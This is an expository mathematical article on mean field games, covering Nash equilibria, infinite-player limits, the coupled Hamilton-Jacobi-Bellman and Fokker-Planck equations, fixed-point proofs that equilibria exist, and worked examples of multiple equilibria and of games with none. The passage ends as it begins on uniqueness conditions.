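# Mean field games: the infinite-player limit and the treatment of multiple equilibria as sets

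## Games with very many small players

Mean field game theory studies games with very large populations of similar players, none of whom has a noticeable effect alone. In a standard example, each driver choosing a route cares how many others choose the same one, but no single car makes the road slow. The theory replaces the large finite population with an infinite one, so each player responds to the share of the population in each possible position, and how those shares change over time, instead of to many individual rivals. These shares form a distribution, and an equilibrium is a path of the distribution that results when every player expects that path and responds to it as well as possible.

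Two groups developed the theory independently around 2005. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions worked in Paris with economics and finance in mind. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines came from control engineering, where road traffic and the power levels of wireless devices raise similar problems. Most of the harder questions in the field arise because many of these games have several equilibria, and a player in the same starting position can face quite different costs in each.

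### Games and Nash equilibria

A game has a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that gives each player a number for every combination of strategies. Economists usually treat this number as a payoff, which the player maximises, while much of the mean field literature treats it as a cost, which the player minimises. The two differ only by a sign.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. If $J_i$ is the cost of player $i$, the combination $(s_1,\dots,s_N)$ is an equilibrium when, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i'$,

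$$J_i(s_1,\dots,s_i,\dots,s_N)\le J_i(s_1,\dots,s_i',\dots,s_N).$$

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines equilibrium slightly differently, in the form that carries over to infinite populations. One combination of strategies, one for each player, counters another if each strategy in it is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second combination. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself, so finding an equilibrium means finding a fixed point. Nash used a fixed-point theorem to show that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may randomise.

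He also remarked that players can be better off in one equilibrium of a game than in another. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both swerve to their right, neither loses anything. If both swerve to their left, they pass each other but scrape the hedge, and each loses 1. If they choose differently, they collide and lose 5. Both swerving right and both swerving left are equilibria, but each driver loses 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

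Large games call for a weaker notion of equilibrium, the $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, in which no player can lower their cost by more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone. Strategies from an infinite-population model are rarely exact equilibria of the finite game the model approximates, but the possible gain from deviating usually shrinks as the population grows.

In a symmetric game, all players have the same strategies and the same cost function, and each player's cost depends on how many of the others do each thing, not on which ones do it. The empirical measure records these numbers as a distribution that gives each of the $N$ players weight $1/N$ at that player's current state, or at that player's choice if players choose only once. Suppose 300 drivers choose between two roads. If a share $p$ of them takes road A, the trip takes $10+20p$ minutes on A and $20+10(1-p)$ minutes on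 B. The two times are equal at $p=2/3$, so 200 drivers on A and 100 on B is an equilibrium, in which every trip takes 23 minutes and 20 seconds.

*A short course on Mean field games* (Cardaliaguet, 2021) treats the general one-shot version, where player $i$ picks a point $x_i$ to minimise $F(x_i,m)$ and $m$ is the empirical measure of the other players' choices. If equilibria of the $N$-player games converge to some distribution $\bar m$, then $\bar m$ puts all its weight on points that minimise $F(\cdot,\bar m)$. In the road example, this means that no road in use is slower than another. Conversely, if $N$ is large enough and every player draws a choice independently from such an $\bar m$, the result is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, because by the law of large numbers the other players' choices are distributed almost exactly as $\bar m$.

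### From a large number to a continuum

Economists had long assumed perfect competition, in which no buyer or seller influences prices, but used models with finitely many traders, in which everyone has a little influence. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a continuum of traders*, found this paradoxical and proposed a market with as many traders as there are points in an interval. The market total is an integral over the traders' purchases, and changing the integrand at one point does not change the integral. One trader's influence is therefore exactly zero, but a group that fills a positive fraction of the interval can still affect the total.

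Aumann compared modelling traders as a continuum to fluid mechanics, which treats a fluid as continuous because following each of its finitely many particles would be hopeless. His main theorem is that with a continuum of traders, the core of a market coincides with the allocations that competitive prices produce. The core is the set of allocations that no group of traders can improve on by trading only among themselves. The theorem is false for any finite number of traders, so he was using the continuum for more than easier calculations. He noted that the continuous model does not fit a market with a participant as large as General Motors, whose influence is not negligible.

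Schmeidler's *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (1973) extended Nash's existence theorem to a continuum of players. "Nonatomic" means that no single player has positive weight. Under a restriction on the payoffs, Schmeidler also proved that there are equilibria in which no player randomises.

In these games, each player chooses only once. The idea was not applied to differential games, in which players control their states continuously through time, until the 2000s. In a 2006 note, Lasry and Lions started from Nash equilibria of $N$ players in long-run stochastic problems and derived the limiting equations as $N$ goes to infinity. They also coined the name "mean field games", which Lasry and Lions (2007) explain as an analogy with statistical mechanics, where a particle responds to the averaged effect of many others.

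Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large population stochastic dynamic games*, reached much the same structure by studying agents with limited information. Each agent sees only its own state and some statistics about the make-up of the population, and the task is to find strategies that are nearly optimal given that information. They called their answer the Nash certainty equivalence principle. The population may contain several classes of agent with different laws of motion, and the model then has one distribution for each class.

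### The game in continuous time

Each of $N$ players has a state $X^i_t$, a point in $d$-dimensional space $\mathbb{R}^d$ that may stand for a position, an inventory or a level of wealth. The player steers it with a control $\alpha^i_t$ from time 0 to a final time $T$:

$$dX^i_t=\alpha^i_t\,dt+s\,dW^i_t.$$

Here $W^1,\dots,W^N$ are independent Brownian motions, the standard model of continuous random jitter, and $s$ sets the strength of the noise. In one dimension, over a short time $dt$, the player moves by $\alpha^i_t\,dt$ on purpose and by a random amount of variance $s^2dt$ by accident. The player's cost is

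$$J_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T\Big(L(X^i_t,\alpha^i_t)+F(X^i_t,\mu^N_t)\Big)dt+G(X^i_T,\mu^N_T)\right],$$

where $\mu^N_t$ is the empirical measure of the states at time $t$. The function $L$ is the price of steering, $F$ is the running cost of being at a given place when the population has a given distribution, and $G$ is the cost of where the player ends up. This is essentially the set-up that Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015), in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*, use. They leave the player's own state out of the average, which changes it by an amount of order $1/N$.

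The equilibria also depend on what information the controls may use. A closed-loop control is a function of the states that the player observes, for example $\alpha^i(t,X^1_t,\dots,X^N_t)$. An open-loop control is a function only of the random noises and the starting positions. If one player deviates under closed-loop controls, the states change and the other players' controls respond. Under open-loop controls, the deviation doesn't affect the noises or starting positions, so the other players' controls stay the same. An equilibrium of one kind therefore need not be an equilibrium of the other. Lacker (2018), in *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game*, points to an $N$-player game with exactly one equilibrium of each kind, both explicit. The two differ for every finite $N$ but converge to the same limit.

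Closed-loop equilibria lead to a system of partial differential equations. Let $v^i(t,x_1,\dots,x_N)$ be the expected remaining cost of player $i$ when the players stand at $x_1,\dots,x_N$ at time $t$ and all follow their equilibrium strategies. Write $D$ for a gradient, $\Delta$ for the Laplacian (the sum of second derivatives), and

$$H(x,p)=\sup_a\{-a\cdot p-L(x,a)\}$$

for the Hamiltonian, which packages the player's choice of the best control. If no noise hits all players at once, the functions satisfy

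$$-\partial_t v^i-\frac{s^2}{2}\sum_{j=1}^N\Delta_{x_j}v^i+H(x_i,D_{x_i}v^i)+\sum_{j\ne i}D_pH(x_j,D_{x_j}v^j)\cdot D_{x_j}v^i=F(x_i,\mu^N),$$

with $v^i=G(x_i,\mu^N)$ at time $T$. The Laplacians account for the noise of every player. The last sum on the left accounts for the others' steering: player $j$ moves with velocity $-D_pH(x_j,D_{x_j}v^j)$, and the prospects of player $i$ change as $x_j$ does.

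This Nash system consists of $N$ equations for $N$ unknown functions, each a function of all $N$ states, and every equation contains the gradients of all the other unknowns. Ten players on a line, with a grid of 100 points for each, already require $10^{20}$ grid points. Symmetry helps somewhat because, as Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues observe, every $v^i$ comes from a single function of the player's own state and the empirical measure of the others. But that function still depends on where all the others are, and it changes with $N$. To play such an equilibrium, every agent also needs to know the state and characteristics of every other agent, which was the practical burden that troubled Huang and colleagues.

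### Equilibrium in the limit

The infinite population removes most of this difficulty, for two reasons. Stating them requires a distance between distributions. The 1-Wasserstein distance $W_1(m,m')$ is the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn $m$ into $m'$. Equivalently, it is the smallest value of $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$ over pairs of random variables $(X,X')$ with distributions $m$ and $m'$, respectively.

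If one player out of $N$ moves by a distance $r$, the empirical measure moves by at most $r/N$ in $W_1$. So as long as $F$ and $G$ do not change abruptly with the distribution, a player's direct influence on the common environment shrinks like $1/N$. In the continuum it is zero, as in Aumann's market.

The other reason is independence. Cardaliaguet considers $N$ particles with independent noises and independent starting points, where each particle's drift is a Lipschitz function of its own position and the empirical measure. As $N$ grows, each particle stays closer to a limiting particle whose drift depends on its own probability distribution, and the empirical measure converges to that distribution. The individual randomness averages out, though a noise common to all the particles would not. For games this is only a heuristic, since the players' strategies also change with $N$, and turning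 it into theorems has taken a good deal of work.

A typical player in the limit faces a flow of measures, a path $m(t)$ that gives the population's distribution at each time. The path is usually deterministic, and the player cannot alter it. *On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games* (2014) defines an equilibrium in two steps.

1. For a given flow $m$, find an optimal control for a single player who treats $m$ as fixed.
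2. Choose $m$ so that, at every time $t$, the distribution of the optimally steered state is $m(t)$.

A flow that passes both steps, together with the optimal control, is a mean field equilibrium. Huang and colleagues express the two steps as maps, one from flows to optimal strategies and one from strategies to the flows they generate, and look for a fixed point of the composition. The definition does not guarantee that a fixed point exists or is unique.

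One first solves the player's optimisation problem with $m$ fixed, and then imposes consistency. Imposing consistency first and optimising over controls and distribution together gives the problem of a planner who directs the whole population, which generally has a different solution.

Each step has its own partial differential equation. For the optimisation, the central object is the value function $u(t,x)$, the least expected cost from time $t$ onwards for a player who is at $x$ and faces the flow $m$. It satisfies the dynamic programming principle:

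$$u(t,x)=\inf_\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\int_t^{t+\tau}\big(L(X_r,\alpha_r)+F(X_r,m(r))\big)dr+u(t+\tau,X_{t+\tau})\right].$$

A player may plan only as far as $t+\tau$, counting $u(t+\tau,\cdot)$ as the cost of wherever they then are, and loses nothing by it. Expanding the right-hand side for small $\tau$ gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation,

$$-\partial_t u-\frac{s^2}{2}\Delta u+H(x,Du)=F(x,m(t)),\qquad u(T,x)=G(x,m(T)).$$

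The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for $u$ is solved backward in time, because the terminal cost fixes $u$ at $T$. Its solution gives the best control, $-D_pH(x,Du(t,x))$. When steering costs $|a|^2/2$, this control is $-Du$, so the player steers in the direction in which $u$ decreases fastest, and faster where the slope is steeper.

For consistency one needs the distribution that results when the whole population steers in this way from an initial distribution $\lambda$. The Fokker-Planck equation describes it:

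$$\partial_t m-\frac{s^2}{2}\Delta m-\mathrm{div}\big(m\,D_pH(x,Du)\big)=0,\qquad m(0)=\lambda.$$

The Laplacian spreads the population out, as heat spreads through a metal bar, and the divergence term moves it at the velocities the players choose. This equation runs forward from time 0.

Neither equation can be solved before the other, because the value at time $t$ depends on where the population will be later, and where the population goes depends on the slope of the value. Cardaliaguet describes the $m$ in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation as what the agents anticipate, and equilibrium as the case where the anticipation is correct. The pair is still a great simplification, replacing the finite game's $N$ equations in $Nd$ space variables with two equations in $d$. Under suitable regularity conditions, its solution also gives an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the finite game, in which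 all $N$ players use the control $-D_pH(x,Du(t,x))$, each looking only at their own state, and $\varepsilon$ tends to zero as $N$ grows.

### Players with a common target

There is a one-dimensional game in which all of this reduces to a single equation for a single number. A player moves by $dX=a\,dt+s\,dW$ and pays

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T\frac{a_t^2}{2}\,dt+\frac{(X_T-h(m_T))^2}{2}\right],$$

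where $m_t$, with a subscript, is the mean of the population at time $t$, and $h$ is a given continuous function. Each player wants to finish near the target $h(m_T)$ without paying too much to get there, and the position of the target depends on where everybody finishes. The game is a close relative of one that Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom (2018), in *Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game*, analyse. Their terminal cost is $(X_T+g(m_T))^2/2$, so their $g$ plays the role of $-h$, and they add a running cost that depends on the player's position.

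Start with the optimisation. A player who treats the flow as fixed sees the target as a fixed number $y=h(m_T)$. Since steering costs $a^2/2$, the Hamiltonian is $p^2/2$ and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation reads

$$-\partial_t u-\frac{s^2}{2}\partial_{xx}u+\frac{(\partial_x u)^2}{2}=0,\qquad u(T,x)=\frac{(x-y)^2}{2}.$$

The terminal cost is quadratic, so it is natural to try $u(t,x)=p(t)(x-y)^2/2+c(t)$. Substituting, and matching the terms in $(x-y)^2$ and the terms without $x$, gives

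$$p'=p^2,\quad p(T)=1,\qquad\qquad c'=-\frac{s^2}{2}p,\quad c(T)=0.$$

The solutions are $p(t)=1/(1+T-t)$ and $c(t)=\frac{s^2}{2}\ln(1+T-t)$. (In the game of Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom the equation for $p$ has an extra term $-1$, which comes from their running cost.) At time 0 the value is therefore

$$u(0,x)=\frac{(x-y)^2}{2(1+T)}+\frac{s^2}{2}\ln(1+T).$$

The case without noise gives a quick check. A player moving at constant speed $a$ has cost $a^2T/2+(x+aT-y)^2/2$. The best speed is $a=(y-x)/(1+T)$, which gives a cost of $(x-y)^2/(2(1+T))$, as expected. This cost falls as $T$ grows. Noise adds a constant that depends on neither the player's choice of speed nor the target.

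The optimal control is minus the slope of $u$,

$$a(t,x)=\frac{y-x}{1+T-t}.$$

Now let the whole population steer this way. The noise averages to zero, so the mean obeys $\frac{d}{dt}m_t=(y-m_t)/(1+T-t)$. The gap $y-m_t$ then shrinks in proportion to $1+T-t$, from $y-m_0$ at the start to $(y-m_0)/(1+T)$ at the end, and so

$$m_T=\frac{m_0+Ty}{1+T}.$$

The final mean is a weighted average of the starting mean and the target, and the target's weight grows with the time available.

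Consistency requires $y=h(m_T)$. Writing $m$ for the unknown final mean, the equilibria are the solutions of

$$m=\frac{m_0+T\,h(m)}{1+T}.$$

The number $m$ determines the target $h(m)$ and hence the optimal control, which together with the initial distribution determines the whole flow of measures. Each solution $m$ therefore corresponds to exactly one equilibrium. Changing the target only shifts the distribution, so the variance at time $T$ is always $\mathrm{Var}(X_0)/(1+T)^2+s^2T/(1+T)$.

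For example, take $T=1$, $m_0=0$ and $h(m)=1+m/2$. If the players expect a final mean of $m$, they aim for $h(m)$ and the mean ends halfway between 0 and that target. If they expect 0, they aim for 1 and the mean ends at 1/2. If they expect 1/2, they aim for 5/4 and the mean ends at 5/8, which is closer to what they expected but still different. The only correct expectation is $2/3$, which gives a target of $4/3$ and a final mean of $2/3$.

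With $N$ players, a player who finished one unit further to the right would move the mean by $1/N$ and the target by roughly $h'(m)/N$, and an exact equilibrium has to take this into account. The calculation is simpler with a continuum of players because no single player affects the mean or the target.

If $h$ is a straight line with slope $1/2$, there is only one solution. A curved $h$ may allow several, and a player who starts at $x$ then generally has a different value in each equilibrium, because the value at time 0 contains the term $(x-h(m))^2/(2(1+T))$.

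## Existence of an equilibrium: the fixed point of a set-valued map

In the game with a common target, every player had exactly one optimal response to each expected final mean, so finding an equilibrium meant solving one equation for one number. In many games, players have several optimal responses to some expectations. The best-response map $\Phi$ then sends a flow of measures $m$ to the set of all flows the population could generate when every player responds optimally, however they break ties. An equilibrium is a flow that belongs to its own set of responses, $m\in\Phi(m)$.

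### Two roads

Take the two roads of the previous section, subtract ten minutes from every trip and count time in units of ten minutes. If a fraction $p$ of the drivers takes road A, the trip costs $2p$ on A and $1+(1-p)$ on B. Drivers who expect $p<2/3$ all prefer A, and drivers who expect $p>2/3$ all prefer B. At $p=2/3$ both roads cost $4/3$ and any split is optimal, so

$$\Phi(p)=\begin{cases}\{1\} & p<2/3,\\ [0,1] & p=2/3,\\ \{0\} & p>2/3.\end{cases}$$

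The only fixed point is $2/3$. If indifferent drivers always take A, the response becomes an ordinary function that jumps from 1 to 0 just after $2/3$ and never equals $p$. The only tie-breaking rule that gives a fixed point sends two thirds of the drivers to A, and the drivers' preferences give no reason to choose that rule.

The equilibrium also depends on drivers being able to break ties differently from one another. If they all had to act alike, the response at $2/3$ would be the two-point set $\{0,1\}$, which doesn't contain $2/3$.

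### The fixed-point theorem

Kakutani proved the relevant theorem for Euclidean space in 1941, and Fan and Glicksberg extended it to infinite-dimensional spaces in 1952. In the form that *A note on mean field games of controls with state constraints* (2021) uses, it concerns a non-empty, compact, convex set $S$ in a locally convex Hausdorff space. This is a large class of vector spaces that includes the space of signed measures with weak convergence. Let $\Phi$ assign to each point of $S$ a subset of $S$, and suppose that

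- every set $\Phi(m)$ is non-empty and convex, and
- the graph of $\Phi$ is closed, meaning that if $m_n\to m$, $m_n'\to m'$ and $m_n'\in\Phi(m_n)$ for every $n$, then $m'\in\Phi(m)$.

Then the set of fixed points is non-empty and compact.

The road example satisfies all these conditions with $S=[0,1]$. If all indifferent drivers take A, the graph is not closed, because the response to any expectation slightly above $2/3$ is 0, but 0 is not a response to $2/3$. If indifferent drivers must all act alike, the graph is closed, but the set of responses to $2/3$ is not convex.

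Schmeidler's 1973 theorem for a continuum of players who choose once rests on the same fixed-point theorem. He applies it to the compact convex set of functions that assign each player a randomised choice among finitely many actions. Nobody needs to randomise if payoffs depend on the other players only through the total share taking each action. By a theorem of Aumann's, if each member of a continuum picks from their own set, the averages they can produce together form a convex set, even if the individual sets are not convex. The population can therefore split among actions instead of each player randomising, as with the drivers at $2/3$.

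Mas-Colell (1984), in *On a theorem of Schmeidler*, described a game by the distribution of payoff functions in the population instead of a list of players. An equilibrium is then a joint distribution of payoff functions and actions that puts all its weight on pairs in which the action is optimal. If the population's distribution of actions is held fixed, the set of joint distributions with this property is convex, because any mixture of two of them also has it. The existence proofs for mean field games follow the same pattern, with starting positions and paths in place of payoff functions and actions.

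### Relaxed controls

In continuous time, a best response may not exist. Suppose a player starts at 0, can only move at velocity $+1$ or $-1$, faces no noise and wants to minimize $\int_0^T X_t^2\,dt$. By switching direction every $1/n$ units of time, the player stays within $1/n$ of 0 and keeps the integral below or equal to $T/n^2$. The player can therefore make the integral arbitrarily small, but not 0, because that would require standing still.

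As $n$ grows, these controls do not converge to any function of time with values $\pm1$, but the share of time the player spends on each action tends to one half in every short interval. A relaxed control describes such shares by assigning to each time $t$ a probability distribution $\Lambda_t$ over actions. The player then moves at the average velocity $\int a\,\Lambda_t(da)$ and incurs the average cost of steering. With half the weight on each direction, the player stays at 0 and incurs no cost. If the set of actions is compact, so is the set of relaxed controls, and every minimising sequence therefore has a convergent subsequence.

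Convexity requires a different kind of randomness, in the players' choice of control. Suppose players start at 0, can move at any speed up to 1, and want to finish far from the population's mean, with terminal cost $-(X_T-m_T)^2$. A player who expects a positive mean goes to $-T$, and one who expects a negative mean goes to $T$. If the control can depend only on time, everyone does the same thing. The best responses to a mean of 0 are then "all go to $T$" and "all go to $-T$", which do not form a convex set, and no equilibrium exists. If players can instead randomize at the start, every split between the two ends is a best response to 0, and the even split is an equilibrium because its mean is 0.

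In that game, the players could also split without tossing coins, half of them simply going each way. Bressan and Nguyen (2022), in *Generic Properties of First Order Mean Field Games*, describe a variant in which this fails. Each player has a label $\xi$ between 0 and 1 and wants to finish far from

$$b(\xi)=\int_0^1 e^{-|\zeta-\xi|^2}x(T,\zeta)\,d\zeta,$$

an aggregate of final positions that gives more weight to players with nearby labels. Wherever $b(\xi)\neq0$, the player goes to the end on the other side of 0, so $\int b(\xi)x(T,\xi)\,d\xi=-T\int|b(\xi)|\,d\xi$, which is negative unless $b$ vanishes. But this integral is a double integral of $x(T,\zeta)x(T,\xi)$ against a positive definite kernel, so it cannot be negative. Hence $b$ is zero everywhere, which is impossible if every player is at $T$ or $-T$. The only equilibrium is one in which each player goes to each end with probability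 one half.

### The existence proof

Lacker (2014), in *Mean field games via controlled martingale problems*, combined both kinds of randomness. His player chooses a joint distribution $P$ of a relaxed control and the path it produces. The steps are easiest to follow for the model $dX=a\,dt+s\,dW$ in one dimension, with speeds $|a|\le B$ and bounded continuous costs. Let $m$ now be a probability distribution over whole paths, whose distribution at time $t$ is $m(t)$. The cost of $P$ against $m$ is

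$$J(m,P)=\mathbb{E}^P\left[\int_0^T\!\!\int \big(L(X_t,a)+F(X_t,m(t))\big)\Lambda_t(da)\,dt+G(X_T,m(T))\right],$$

and $\Phi(m)$ is the set of path distributions that come from minimisers $P$.

**A compact convex set.** Over a time $\tau$, the player moves at most $B\tau$ on purpose, and the noise contributes a displacement with fourth moment $3s^4\tau^2$. Every possible path distribution therefore satisfies

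$$\mathbb{E}|X_{t+\tau}-X_t|^4\le C\tau^2,\qquad C=8(B^4T^2+3s^4).$$

Let $S$ be the set of path distributions that start from $\lambda$ and satisfy this bound. A mixture of two distributions in $S$ is also in $S$, so $S$ is convex. By Kolmogorov's criterion, the bound controls the oscillation of paths uniformly over $S$, which makes $S$ compact under weak convergence. Lacker uses a condition on smooth test functions instead, because in his model both the drift and the noise may depend on the control and the population.

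The joint distributions $P$ that a player can achieve form a compact set, and $J(m,P)$ is continuous in $P$. A minimum therefore exists, so the set of best responses to $m$ is non-empty.

The set of best responses to a given $m$ is convex. The achievable $P$ form a convex set, and $J(m,P)$ is linear in $P$ because it is an expectation under $P$. If $P$ and $P'$ are both optimal, $\theta P+(1-\theta)P'$ is too, where a share $\theta$ of the population follows $P$ and the rest follows $P'$. $J$ need not be linear in $m$, so $F$ and $G$ can depend on $m$ in any continuous way.

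**Closed graph.** Let $m_n\to m$, and let $P_n$ be optimal against $m_n$, with path distributions converging to $m'$. By compactness, a subsequence of the $P_n$ converges to some $P$, whose path distribution is $m'$. To see that $P$ is optimal against $m$, take any competitor $P'$. For every $n$,

$$J(m_n,P_n)\le J(m_n,P').$$

Both sides converge, so $J(m,P)\le J(m,P')$. If the drift depends on the population, $P'$ may not be achievable against $m_n$. In that case, Lacker keeps the competitor's control and noise but solves the equation of motion again with $m_n$ in place of $m$. Because the drift is Lipschitz, the new path stays close to the old one.

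The fixed-point theorem now gives an $m$ with $m\in\Phi(m)$. The flow $m(t)$ is deterministic here; random flows need a larger space.

For unbounded controls, Lacker restricts the actions to balls of increasing radius, finds an equilibrium for each, and takes a limit. This works if the steering cost grows as a higher power of the speed than the power at which the other costs grow in the position and the population. Large speeds then add more to the steering cost than they can save in the other costs, so the equilibria satisfy a bound that does not depend on the radius.

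The coins and relaxed controls can often be removed afterwards. Lacker first averages $\Lambda_t$ over all the players who are at $x$ at time $t$, which gives a control that depends only on $t$ and $x$. By a result of Brunick and Shreve, there is a process that follows this control and has the same distribution as before at every time. The cost is also unchanged, so the flow is still an equilibrium. To replace the remaining mixture with one action, he assumes that for every mixture of actions there is a single action with the same average drift and noise and no greater cost. If steering costs $|a|^2/2$ and all speeds are available, the average speed is such an action, because the square is convex. The assumption fails for the player who can only move at $\pm1$, because an equal mixture of the two speeds has average $0$, and the player cannot stand still.

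In the game of players who avoid the mean, this construction gives the control "move right if $x>0$, left if $x<0$". A player who starts at 0 can go either way under this rule, so it doesn't determine the path without the coin toss. Lacker notes that this ambiguity can arise when the noise may vanish, and that it disappears if the noise is uniformly positive and independent of the control. In that case his theorem also covers costs that are discontinuous in the player's position, and costs that depend on a player's rank in the population.

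### When the best response is unique

If every $\Phi(m)$ contains just one flow, a closed graph in a compact set makes $\Phi$ a continuous map, and the theorem reduces to Schauder's, which says that a continuous map from a compact convex set into itself has a fixed point. This is usually the case when there is noise and the Hamiltonian is smooth. The value function $u$ is then smooth, $-D_pH(x,Du)$ is the only optimal control, and the Fokker-Planck equation gives one flow.

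The target game also has a unique response, but Lacker's theorem does not cover it because the steering and terminal costs are both quadratic. If the target function satisfies $|h|\le M$, existence can be proved directly. The response to a final mean $m$ is $(m_0+Th(m))/(1+T)$, which is continuous in $m$ and maps $[-R,R]$ into itself for $R=\max(|m_0|,M)$. By the intermediate value theorem, it has a fixed point.

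Without noise, ties are harder to rule out, since a player halfway between two attractive places may have two optimal paths. Bressan and Nguyen consider games in which velocity is affine and the running cost uniformly convex in the control, the starting positions have a bounded density, and players react to finitely many averages over the population. For fixed dynamics, running costs and averages, they prove that a generic choice of terminal cost and starting positions makes the best response unique for almost every player, whatever the population does. Schauder's theorem then gives an equilibrium without randomisation. "Generic" means that the choice lies in the intersection of countably many open dense sets, so a specific game may still be an exception.

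These theorems do not show how to find the fixed point, and iterating best responses may lead away from it. In another of Bressan and Nguyen's examples, players in the plane start at the origin and have a common target that depends on their final mean position. If they expect a mean at distance $r\le1$ from the origin, their best responses produce a mean at distance $2r/(1+r^2)$, rotated by a fixed angle. The origin is the only equilibrium. But if players expect a mean at distance 0.1, repeated best responses move it to distance 0.198, then 0.381, then 0.666, and eventually it rotates near the unit circle.

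### Hamiltonians with kinks

Ties also cause a problem in the differential equations. If a player can only move with velocity $\pm1$ and the running cost does not depend on the choice of velocity, the Hamiltonian is $H(p)=|p|$, which has no derivative at $p=0$. The drift in the Fokker-Planck equation is therefore undetermined wherever the value function is flat.

Osborne and Smears (2022), in *Analysis and Numerical Approximation of Stationary Second-Order Mean Field Game Partial Differential Inclusions*, let the drift lie in a set. They replace the derivative of $H$ with the subdifferential $\partial_pH(x,p)$, which contains the slopes of all the planes that touch the graph of $H(x,\cdot)$ at $p$ and lie on or below it everywhere. For $|p|$ this is $\{-1\}$ if $p<0$, $\{1\}$ if $p>0$, and the whole interval $[-1,1]$ at $p=0$. In their stationary games, players enter at a rate $g(x)$ and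 leave at the boundary, and without discounting the equation for the density becomes

$$-\frac{s^2}{2}\Delta m-g\in\mathrm{div}\big(m\,\partial_pH(x,Du)\big).$$

This is a partial differential inclusion, meaning that the equation must hold for some drift field with values in $\partial_pH(x,Du(x))$. Osborne and Smears point out that $\partial_pH$ is the closed convex hull of the drifts that optimal controls produce. Players in the same place can therefore choose different optimal controls, and the equation contains only the average of the resulting drifts.

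The existence proof applies Kakutani's theorem to drift fields instead of flows. Each drift field no faster than the maximum speed produces a density, which is then used to solve for the value function. The set-valued map sends the original drift field to the set of all drift fields compatible with that value function. These sets are convex because subdifferentials are convex.

In an example on the interval $(-1,1)$, players enter evenly across the middle half and leave at the ends. In equilibrium, the running cost is 0 in the middle half and 1 outside it. The value function is constant at about 0.107 on the middle half, so both directions are optimal there. Outside it, players go to the nearer end at full speed. The equilibrium density requires a drift of 0 in the middle half, which no individual player can choose.

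### Players confined to a region

When players may not leave a closed region, they can pile up on its boundary. Their distribution then need not have a density, and the usual pair of equations becomes hard to interpret. *Existence and uniqueness for Mean Field Games with state constraints* (Cannarsa and Capuani, 2017) avoids the equations and works with distributions over paths in games without noise. Given such a distribution $\eta$, a player starting at $x$ has one or more optimal paths that stay in the region. The response set $E(\eta)$ contains every path distribution that has the prescribed starting positions and, for almost every $x$, puts its weight on these paths. An equilibrium is an $\eta$ with $\eta\in E(\eta)$, and Kakutani's theorem shows that one exists.

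Convexity is easy to prove in this formulation because any mixture of two distributions carried by optimal paths is also carried by optimal paths. Proving that the graph is closed is harder, because a path that stays in the allowed region from one starting point may leave it when started from a nearby one. The method extends to players who control their acceleration, as in *Deterministic mean field games with control on the acceleration and state constraints* (2021), and to players who choose when to leave, as in *A note on existence and asymptotic behavior of Lagrangian equilibria* (2024).

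*Constrained mean field games equilibria as fixed point of random lifting* (Capuani and Marigonda, 2022) treats the construction as a general operation. It begins with a set-valued map that sends each player's starting point to a set of paths. The lift of this map sends a distribution of starting points to the set of all path distributions that arise when the players at each point distribute themselves over that point's set of paths. Equilibria are fixed points of the lifted map.

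### Games without an equilibrium

An equilibrium can exist even when the hypotheses of the fixed-point theorem fail. For instance, when best responses move up whenever the population does, arguments based on order can replace convexity. But dropping a hypothesis can leave a game with no equilibrium.

Lacker gives an example that amounts to the target game with $h(m)=2m$ and $T=1$. The equilibrium condition becomes

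$$m=\frac{m_0+2m}{2}=m+\frac{m_0}{2},$$

which has no solution unless $m_0=0$, when every $m$ is a solution. Whatever final mean the players expect, they overshoot it by $m_0/2$. Responses are unique and continuous here, but no compact set of flows contains its own responses. Capping the speed at $B$ restores compactness and with it an equilibrium. If there is no noise and everyone starts at $m_0>0$, all players move at speed $B$ and finish at $m_0+B$. As the cap rises, this equilibrium goes off to infinity instead of converging. Lacker's condition on growth excludes the example because steering costs and terminal costs both grow quadratically.

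In Bressan and Nguyen's example, the set-valued map does not have a closed graph. Players start at 0 and choose a control $|u|\le1$. Their positions obey $\dot x=u-b(t)^2$, where $b(t)$ is the population's mean position, and at time $T$ every player must be at position 0 or position $T$. Each player minimizes $\int_0^T u^2\,dt$, minus a reward of $2T$ for finishing at position $T$.

Suppose the players expect $b$ to be 0 for all $t$. Going to $T$ at full speed costs $T-2T=-T$, while staying put costs 0, so everyone goes to $T$ and the mean is not 0. If they expect any other $b$, a player falls short of $T$ by $\int_0^T b^2\,dt$ even at full speed, so everyone must finish at 0. The cheapest way to do this is a constant control equal to the time average $c$ of $b^2$. (Bressan and Nguyen give the control as 0, which would not bring the player back to 0, but their conclusion stands.) All players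 then follow the same path, so in equilibrium $\dot b=c-b^2$ with $b(0)=b(T)=0$. If $c>0$, the solution $\sqrt c\tanh(\sqrt c\,t)$ is positive at time $T$, which violates $b(T)=0$. If $c=0$, then $b$ is 0, which contradicts the assumption that it isn't. So there is no equilibrium, and randomising doesn't help because the players have a unique best response whatever $b$ they expect.

As the expected $b$ shrinks to 0, the responses converge to staying at 0, but staying at 0 is not a response to $b=0$. In the proof, the competitor that goes to $T$ against $b=0$ has no nearby counterpart against a small positive $b$, because the terminal constraint rules out finishing just short of $T$. The minimum cost therefore jumps from 0 to $-T$ at $b=0$.

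## Uniqueness conditions and the master equation

Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium but does not limit their number. In the target game, the equilibria are the solutions of

$$m=\varphi(m),\qquad \varphi(m)=\frac{m_0+T\,h(m)}{1+T},$$

and there is at most one if $\varphi$ is decreasing, or if its slope stays below 1. Uniqueness theorems for general games use the same idea. But a map between distributions can be "decreasing" in several senses, and each sense leads to its own theorem.

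### Lasry-Lions monotonicity

Lasry and Lions assume that, for all distributions $m$ and $m'$,

$$\int\big(F(x,m)-F(x,m')\big)\,(m-m')(dx)\ge0,$$

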